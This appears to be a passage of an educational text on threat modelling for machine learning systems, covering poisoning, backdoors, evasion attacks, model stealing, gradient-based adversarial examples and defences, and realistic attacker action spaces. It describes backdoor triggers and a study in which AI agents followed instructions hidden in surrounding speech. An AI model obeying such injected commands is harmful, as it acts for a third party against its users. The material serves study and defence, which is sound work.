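# Threat modelling for machine learning systems: small input perturbations, supply chains, people and deployment

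## What a threat model of a machine learning system contains

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect in a system, who might attack it, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Security engineers write threat models for all kinds of computer systems before they choose defences, because a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. For example, a password keeps strangers out of a database but doesn't stop an employee who knows it from copying the contents. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of selected data.

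A machine learning system contains at least one component that learns its behaviour from examples instead of being programmed line by line. Developers collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model then produces answers for new inputs. This gives attackers openings that an ordinary program lacks. They can change the model without touching any code if they can change the examples, and even if they can only submit inputs, they can search for one that the model gets wrong.

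Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and defences against them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 1988 paper and to work in 2004 on fooling spam filters. They count more than 11,000 publications in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

### Assets, attackers and goals

An *asset* is anything the owner of a system values. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* includes staff, equipment and intangibles such as reputation. For a machine learning system, the assets usually include the training data, which may contain customers' private records; the parameters, which may have been expensive to produce; and the correctness of the answers other people rely on.

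The *attacker* is anyone who deliberately acts against an asset. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by the access they start with. External adversaries have no legitimate access and work through indirect channels, such as a public web page that a developer later copies into a training set. Insiders, such as data labellers, have privileged access. Supply-chain intermediaries run the sites and maintain the software libraries through which models travel between developer and user. End users have valid accounts and misuse the interface the developer gave them.

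Security engineers usually describe the attacker's *goal* as harm to one of three properties:

- *Confidentiality* fails when someone obtains information that the owner meant to keep private, such as training records or the model's parameters.
- *Integrity* fails when the system gives wrong outputs that suit the attacker.
- *Availability* fails when other people can no longer get timely and reliable service.

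Attacks on integrity and availability are easy to confuse in machine learning because both can produce wrong answers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) distinguish them by extent. An attack on availability lowers overall performance until the system may become useless, while an attack on integrity corrupts particular outputs but generally preserves performance. For generative systems, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

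*Knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the system, and *capability* is what the attacker can do to it. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for systems that make predictions. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs when the system is used, or the source code of the learning algorithm and its libraries. An attacker may also be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can insert training examples but somebody else labels them.

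An attacker's *strategy* is how they use their knowledge and capability to reach their goal. Suppose two spammers both want to get one message past a filter, and both can send mail to it. The spammer who knows the filter's parameters can calculate which words to change. The other can train their own substitute filter, find wording that gets past it, and send that wording to the real filter in the hope that it works there too.

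### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A *threat* is a possible cause of harm to an asset. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets the harm happen, and *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose a competitor wants to copy a bank's fraud-detection model. The copying is the threat, and an interface that answers unlimited queries from any account is a vulnerability. To estimate the risk, the bank asks how likely the competitor is to copy the model through that interface over a period such as the next year, and how much that would cost. Limiting queries reduces the risk even if the competitor still wants the model.

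Definitions of "threat" vary. NIST's *Cyber Threat* glossary entry collects about twenty from its own documents, and one of them equates a threat with the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which under most of the others would be a component of risk. Readers should therefore check how a given threat model uses the word.

NIST's risk guidance counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threats, alongside hostile attacks. Research on adversarial machine learning deals with the hostile attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude accidental flaws. NIST also defines "vulnerability" broadly, to include weaknesses in procedures, internal controls, governance and relations with suppliers as well as in software. By that definition, a rule that lets a single engineer approve a release can be a vulnerability, just as a programming error can.

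### From data collection to retraining

A machine learning system passes through a series of stages, and different people control each one. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. A threat model should mark these boundaries because software or staff on the more trusted side tend to act on what they receive.

The developer first collects data from websites, customers, sensors or commercial suppliers. A trust boundary runs between each of those sources and the developer's storage. Employees, contractors, customers or another model then label the data. A human labeller's judgement becomes the correct answer in the system, so the labeller's access to the data is also a trust boundary. Batzolis and colleagues separate labelling from automated data processing because a labeller can see the data and enter false labels.

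The next stage is training, which few developers of text or image systems start from scratch. Many download a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large general collection of data, and fine-tune it, meaning they continue the training on their own examples. The downloaded model file and the software libraries that load it both cross a trust boundary when they enter the developer's machines, which may hold private data.

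Before release, the developer tests the model on examples kept out of training and packages its parameters and code into files. Some developers also sign the files with a cryptographic mark that lets recipients detect later changes, but many models circulate without any such check, according to Batzolis and colleagues. The files then move from the development environment to the machines that serve users, crossing a trust boundary that the release procedure is supposed to guard.

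A deployed model receives inputs from people the developer may not know. Its outputs go to other people or directly into other software, which may respond by blocking a payment or deleting a file. There are trust boundaries on both sides of the model. The output boundary is easy to overlook because the output comes from the developer's own component, even when a stranger's input shaped it.

Monitoring means recording inputs and outputs, watching for unusual patterns and sending some cases to human reviewers, so material from users reaches employees and their tools. To retrain the model, the developer adds recorded inputs, corrections and complaints to the training data and produces a new version. Batzolis and colleagues single out this feedback loop because hostile material submitted during use can end up in the training data and affect every later version. Updates to external libraries and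 models also keep arriving after release, often automatically and without manual review.

Researchers disagree about how finely to divide this cycle. Vassilev and colleagues use two stages for prediction systems, training and deployment, which is enough to classify attacks by when they occur. Batzolis and colleagues object that such a coarse division hides differences between labelling, later adjustment of the model and distribution. They propose 32 stages, starting a new one wherever the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change enough to matter. Their scheme synthesises earlier literature on language models, with no new measurements, and they call its dividing rule a heuristic. The rule still helps engineers, who have to assign each defence to a particular person and need to know where that person's control ends.

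### The six attacks most studied in research

Grosse and colleagues identify six attacks that have received the most research attention. Two of them begin during training.

In *poisoning*, the attacker alters training data or labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The change may degrade the model's overall performance or affect only a few inputs the attacker chose.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch on an image or a rare phrase in a message. The model responds normally to inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test gives little sign of the backdoor.

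In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and submits an input designed to make it make a mistake. Examples include a fraudster wearing a wig to pass a face-recognition check and a researcher adding faint, calculated noise to a photograph.

In *model stealing*, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, an attacker queries a model, records its answers and uses them to build a copy. The copy can be valuable even if its parameters differ from the original's, as long as it performs the same task about as well.

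In *membership inference*, the attacker has a record, such as a particular patient's, and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, so an unusually small error on the record is evidence that it was in the training set.

In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows part of a training record and uses the model to infer a sensitive part they don't know. An attacker who knows a patient's age, town and occupation might try to recover the diagnosis.

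| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker must be able to do | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Change training examples, labels or both | Availability, or integrity if aimed at chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Influence training or supply the model; later get the trigger into an input | Integrity |
| Evasion | Use | Submit a specially made input | Integrity |
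| Model stealing | Use | Send queries and read outputs | Confidentiality of the model |
| Membership inference | Use | Test a known record against the model | Confidentiality of the training data |
| Attribute inference | Use | Query or inspect the model, knowing part of a record | Confidentiality of the training data |

Grosse and colleagues call the last attack property inference in one place and attribute inference in another, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use the two names for different attacks. Attribute inference concerns an individual record, while property inference concerns the whole training set, for example the share of its records that come from one ethnic group. A hospital could suffer either attack without the other, and the people harmed would differ.

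### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with *white-box access* knows the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly to also include knowledge of the training data, the model's design and any defences. Few real attackers know this much. Researchers assume this knowledge mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case, because a defence that depends on the attacker not knowing the system's details may fail once those details leak.

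An attacker with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and see outputs, so the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on how much information the outputs contain. If a spam filter returns a score, the attacker can change one word, see the score fall from 0.93 to 0.91 and keep the change. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker has to search near the point where the answer flips. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but Grosse and colleagues consider the number of queries assumed in much of this research unrealistic in practice.

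*Grey-box access* falls between the two, as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Access can also change during an attack. An attacker who steals a model can examine the copy at leisure, and Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack. A fine-tuned public model is more exposed from the start, because anyone can download the original and study its parameters.

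### An example: an e-mail filter

Consider an invented firm that provides e-mail to other companies and builds a filter to catch spam and fraudulent messages. The filter has these parts:

- **The downloaded text model.** The firm's engineers took a pretrained model from a model hub, a public site from which anyone can download models and datasets. They load it with open-source libraries.
- **Customers' reports.** Every user has a button to report an unwanted message and another to mark a blocked message as wanted. Each click stores the message together with the user's verdict, which serves as its label.
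- **The training job.** Once a week a program fine-tunes the model on the stored reports. An engineer compares the new version with the old one on a fixed set of test messages and approves the release.
- **The scoring service.** The released model gives each incoming message a score from 0 to 1. The service delivers messages with low scores, blocks those with high scores and holds the uncertain ones in between.
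- **The analysts.** A small team opens the held messages and decides whether to deliver them. Their decisions join the customers' reports as training labels.
- **Monitoring and control.** A dashboard shows how many messages the service blocks and how many complaints arrive. The engineer on duty can change the two score limits or restore last week's model.

A threat model of this filter could cover only the model inside the scoring service and the messages it scores wrongly. Grosse and colleagues observe that most academic papers study a model in isolation, although companies generally place theirs inside larger systems. Vassilev and colleagues also include training data and suppliers, but leave attacks on the underlying computing platform to conventional cybersecurity. A narrow scope allows exact experiments, but it may miss the attacker, since NIST warns that adversaries respond to safeguards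 by switching to another target or method, often the easiest one left. The firm has a downloaded model, a report button open to every customer, a weekly release, a team of analysts and an engineer who can change the limits, and it has to decide which of these its threat model must cover.

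## Attacks as small numerical changes to an input

The e-mail firm could write a threat model that covers only one trained model and the inputs that reach it. Much research on evasion uses an even narrower threat model, which also limits how far the attacker may change an input. Researchers call a change within this limit a *bounded perturbation*.

Researchers usually study these changes on images, since a digital image is already a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number takes one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart. Interest in the subject grew after Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could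 make an accurate image classifier choose the wrong label.

### The formula and robust accuracy

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed papers that propose defences and found that well over fifty of them followed nearly the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, which the model classifies correctly, and may add any change up to a fixed size. In most of these papers the attacker then looks for an approximate solution to this problem:

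maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and δ is the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps them fixed and changes the input to increase it. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. In an *untargeted* attack, any wrong label will do.

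*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then causes it to misclassify 30 of those. Its "clean" accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Gilmer and colleagues point out that robust accuracy is an average over the data, so it gives no assurance about any particular input.

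The measured figure also depends on how good the attack is. If the attack misses a harmful change to an input, the model's answer on that input still counts as correct, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

### Measuring the size of a change

Four norms appear often in this research:

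- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ0 is the count of numbers that changed at all. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but researchers use it like one.)

If an attacker changes three numbers by 0.03, −0.01 and 0, the ℓ∞ size is 0.03, the ℓ2 size is about 0.032, the ℓ1 size is 0.04 and the ℓ0 size is 2.

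The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker may make. Researchers usually set the ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image by up to eight levels each. Changing every number by the full eight levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But the ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a single number by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A result under one norm therefore can't substitute for a result under the other.

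### An example with a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The distance of the score from zero is the *margin*. If the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, feature i can move the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, and all the features together can move it by at most

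ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The attacker reaches this maximum on a picture of a cat by lowering every feature with a positive weight by ε and raising every feature with a negative weight by ε. If the absolute weights sum to 10 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314, the score falls by about 0.31. A cat picture with a score of 0.2 then drops to about −0.11 and is classified as a dog. One with a score of 0.4 stays above zero, so no change within the limit can make the model classify it as a dog.

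The shift is large because many tiny changes move the score in the same direction. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 weights, each of size 0.01. Raising or lowering each feature by 0.0314 at random would cancel most of the effects, and the score would typically move by only about 0.01. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such an attack on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by at most ε = 0.25. That limit is large, but the images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits.

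### Finding the change with a gradient

A deep neural network has no single list of weights linking inputs to the score, but an attacker with white-box access can compute the *gradient*, which gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Developers use the same calculation in training, but apply it to the parameters instead of the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the *fast gradient sign method*, which adds ε to every number whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. On a linear classifier, this gives exactly the worst change derived above. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around a typical input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against that assumption, since the networks it tested were less linear in the direction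 of the attack than in a random direction. The single-step attack often works anyway, but a gradient computed at the original input can be inaccurate even a short distance away.

Attackers therefore take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The standard version is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ limit works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
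2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically between ten and a few thousand times.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different altered images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

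Other attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds. In the linear model's cat example, where the score is 0.2, this change is just over 0.2/10 = 0.02 per feature, or about five levels out of 255.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker with black-box access can't compute the gradient but can estimate it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) submit two versions of an image, one shifted slightly in a random direction and the other shifted slightly in the opposite direction. The difference between the two scores shows how steeply the score changes in that direction. Averaging many random directions, each weighted by its score difference, gives an approximate gradient, which the attacker then uses in PGD.

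If the service returns only a label, the attacker has no score to compare. The attacker can instead add random noise to the image many times and count how often the service still returns the desired label. That count rises as the image moves deeper into the desired class, so the attacker can use it in place of a score, but each estimate needs many more queries.

Ilyas and colleagues tested these attacks on an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They chose a wrong label at random for each image and set an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

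| What the attacker sees | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

These 2018 figures are for targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. Recent methods typically need far fewer queries, but the difference between the rows is still useful. Hiding the scores multiplied the attacker's work more than two hundredfold but did not stop the attack.

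### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attacker finds. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current model to alter a batch of training images, updates the parameters using the altered images, and repeats this with the next batch.

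On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step attack and 56.1% against the single-step attack, so the choice of attack changed the result by about ten percentage points.

The attack used in training also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step attacks at this limit, the networks became robust to those attacks but not to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes failed to learn the task and assigned every image to the same class. Even successful adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of change used in training, and it usually lowers clean accuracy, which matters when an engineer compares defences.

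### Certified defences

A better attack may still defeat an adversarially trained model. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a given input. The linear classifier already has such a proof, because dividing the margin by the sum of the absolute weights gives the exact ℓ∞ distance at which the answer can flip. The cat with a score of 0.4 is therefore safe from changes smaller than 0.04 per feature.

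Deep networks need a more indirect method. In *randomised smoothing*, the developer adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input only slightly alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the answer is safe against any change whose ℓ2 size is below

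σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes, the safe distance is about 0.32. To reach the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 with the same noise, the winning class would need about 97.7% of the votes. More noise extends the distance but makes the images harder to classify. And because the developer estimates the vote share from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

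*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the distances certified in this way as typically smaller than changes people can't see, and the extra computation as substantial. The proof is sound, but it usually doesn't cover every change that people would fail to notice.

### Why published defences kept failing

Many other defences looked strong when published but failed soon afterwards. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the methods for detecting altered inputs that they examined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradient useless. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within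 the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't depend on this effect.

A defence can hide the linear classifier's gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the developer rounds every feature to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change to a feature usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD then finds no successful attacks, and the developer reports excellent robust accuracy.

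An attacker can ignore the rounding and move each feature by 0.0314 according to the sign of its weight, as before. If the feature values are spread evenly, about 31% of them cross a rounding point, and each of those changes by 0.1 after rounding. The average change per feature is still 0.0314, so the score still shifts by about 0.31 and the cat with a score of 0.2 is still classified as a dog. Athalye and colleagues broke several real defences with a general version of this method. They ran the defence as designed to get the model's output, but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the component that blocked it.

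In the rounding example, a white-box attacker who relies on the gradient fails, while a black-box attacker who trains a substitute model without rounding may succeed. Gilmer and colleagues call it *hardness inversion* when the reported robustness is higher against a strictly more powerful attacker. This should be impossible, because the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack, so such a result means that the researchers tested the stronger attacker badly.

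Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of this kind:

- A single-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

As expected, a seven-step PGD attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues was more effective when it used the network's own gradients, which left 50.0% accuracy, than when it used gradients from a separately trained copy, which left 64.2%. Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although some defences hide their gradients without showing these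 signs.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an *adaptive* evaluation, meaning one that uses attacks designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using existing techniques. Some of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that could be highest at an input the model still classified correctly.

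### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers responded to these failures partly by agreeing on a common test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest successful change, and one uses the model's scores but not its gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different types of attack helps because some models resist one type but not another.

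RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 models on RobustBench's four main lists. On the list for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It misclassifies 6.4% of the images without any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify about another 18%. None of the 98 models on that list is newer than 2024.

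The record belongs to Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who also reported records on the other three lists.

| Test set and limit | Models listed | Mean robust accuracy | Record reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% |

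The CIFAR-10 record is a real improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, especially since AutoAttack is a harder test than the PGD attack used then. The last 1.57 points of that gain warrant some caution. Amini and colleagues achieved them by taking an existing model with 73.71% robust accuracy and adding a component that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. They note that the gradient through this component is zero in that range, which is one of the conditions that misled earlier evaluations. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack guards against this to some extent, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace an attack adapted to the defence. Anyone relying on those points should therefore look for such an attack.

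A score of 100% may not be possible at the 8/255 limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size and training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They also showed people the altered images that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point. Some of these images no longer looked like the class on their label, so it was a mistake to count the model's answers on them as errors. The human study was small, but it suggests that changes within 8/255 can alter what some of these pictures show.

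### What the numerical model does well

A claim of robust accuracy specifies the test set, the norm, the limit and the attack, so other researchers can repeat the measurement and get nearly the same number. They can also refute the claim with a stronger attack that stays within the same limit. When Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of the thirteen defences, all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

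Fixed rules also let researchers compare models built years apart, and a robustness certificate requires an exact limit on the changes it covers. The e-mail firm could test its scoring model in the same way once it had defined which changes to a message count as small, but the formula doesn't show whether a spammer would stay within that limit.

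## Which inputs a real attacker may use

A spammer trying to get past the e-mail firm's filter has little reason to keep changes to a message within a small numerical limit. The spammer can write a message from scratch and reword it as often as they like, as long as it still advertises the product. The inputs an attacker is able and willing to submit are part of the attacker's *action space*.

An attacker can evade a model without starting from an existing input or keeping the change small. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces by who chooses the starting input and what the finished input must look like or do.

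| Action space | Who chooses the starting input | Requirement on the finished input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance: the attacker receives a random input from the data | A person can't tell it from the original | None found in 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance, as above | It still shows the same content, such as the same person | Pirated boxing stream |
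| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | It looks or sounds like a real input to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries a certain kind of content, or still works | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | None | Stolen phone |

### The action spaces in practice

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate can't substitute another match, and viewers must be able to follow the fight. But the viewers cooperate with the pirate and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates have also re-filmed a television screen. A harasser who posts an intimate picture also has to preserve its content, because the victim must remain recognisable. The people who see that picture, however, are bystanders.

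An attack on a voice assistant might hide a command to buy something in an advertisement or a voicemail. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't announce what it is about to do. If the room is empty, the attacker can play the command without disguising it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks using both noises that people can't understand and recordings 99% similar to a clean original. Gilmer and colleagues leave open which would arouse less suspicion, since a brief odd noise may pass unnoticed in a busy kitchen.

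Newer assistants can also use other software, so a hidden command can do more damage. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 such agents on instructions in a third party's speech or other surrounding sound. When the sounds overlapped, gemini-3-pro-preview followed the instructions in 69.1% of cases on average. The test recorded the agents' actions in an isolated environment, so they caused no real losses. The attacker here adds a new source of sound, so the sound doesn't have to stay close to an existing recording.

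Spammers have more freedom than the pirate. A spammer with a particular message to deliver must keep its content, but one who can send any advertisement can discard every draft the filter blocks. Some spammers put the advertisement in an image designed from scratch to avoid detection. Malware authors can change anything in a program as long as it still runs and does its harm. Some encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it.

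A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can hold up a mask, a photograph or anything else, because nobody is watching. The thief still has to make the object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately, as constraints that can apply to any of the five action spaces.

The people around a system can also change the attacker's action space. Suppose a camera at an entrance is used to recognise banned visitors by their faces. If guards stand next to it, a banned visitor's disguise must pass for a real, uncovered face. If nobody stands there, the visitor can wear anything that confuses the camera. A threat model therefore has to include who else sees or hears the input and what they would do if it seemed odd.

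### The case against the small-change model

Gilmer and colleagues question the security claims of papers that defend only against small changes. Their argument has three premises:

1. A defence presented as a security measure should hinder a plausible attacker.
2. Attackers who have an easier way to reach their goal will take it.
3. In the cases researchers usually cite to justify the small-change model, there is an easier way outside its limit.

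If these premises are true, developers can make a model much more robust to small changes without making the attacker's work any harder.

The most common example is a stop sign that an attacker alters so that a self-driving car misreads it. A subtle alteration takes expertise, and it may fail on a particular car, in different light or from another angle. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, because there is no sign left to recognise. Wind also blows signs over, so designers have to make the car safe at junctions with missing signs even if nobody attacks it.

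Other familiar examples have the same weakness. An intruder who has to impersonate an employee in front of both a camera and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned spectacles that fool only the camera. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could try a spray sold to make number plates unreadable in photographs. Malware authors have no reason to limit themselves to a few changes, particularly when those changes are counted in features that only the defender uses.

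Gilmer and colleagues also object that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but the change is usually large in every norm. For example, a CIFAR-sized picture, 32 by 32 pixels, might have a black left half and a white right half. Moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black, which changes 96 numbers by their full range. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, and its ℓ2 size is about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual limit of 0.5. Raising the limits doesn't solve the problem, because an ℓ∞ limit of 1 would allow the shift but would also let the attacker replace the picture with any other.

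Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to change the inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so an attacker who submits 20 random test images has about a 93% chance of at least one error. For a model with 95% clean accuracy, the chance is about 64%. A defence that gives up clean accuracy for robust accuracy therefore helps this attacker.

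### Necessary but not sufficient

The demand for a plausible attacker applies only to work that claims to improve security. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2018 criticism and the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, adds a note that research on small changes can be valuable basic research with later uses in security. The small-change model in the earlier paper was meant as a toy problem that was easy to measure, in the hope that its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 they seemed not to. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) similarly judged that a decade of work against restricted attackers had achieved only limited results on real systems.

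Robustness to small changes is still necessary for security against a broader attacker, who may make any change that preserves an image's content. Such an attacker may also make tiny changes, so a model that fails on them can't be secure.

Robustness within a perturbation limit isn't sufficient against an attacker who can exceed that limit. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on the handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained. At the time, no published attack had broken it within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background pixels, which left the digits readable but reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to 0%. Their second attack, which drew a line at a random angle across each image, needed no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries.

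An engineer with a limited budget has to decide which weakness to fix first. If random lines fool a model, making it more robust to calculated noise won't delay an attacker who can add lines to the input. Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting with simple transformations and keeping some types out of training, so that the test includes changes the model hasn't seen.

The decision also depends on how often the assumed kind of attacker appears. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended model only if attackers who make small changes were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was never the best choice. Far more than 7.1% of the e-mail firm's messages may be spam, but that would justify such a defence only if the spammers used the kind of attack in the test.

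### Changing features and changing a real object

For many systems, the attacker may not be able to make the small change. A model works on numbers, called *features*, that software computes from a real object such as a program, a web page or an e-mail. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *feature space* of these numbers from the *problem space* of the objects themselves.

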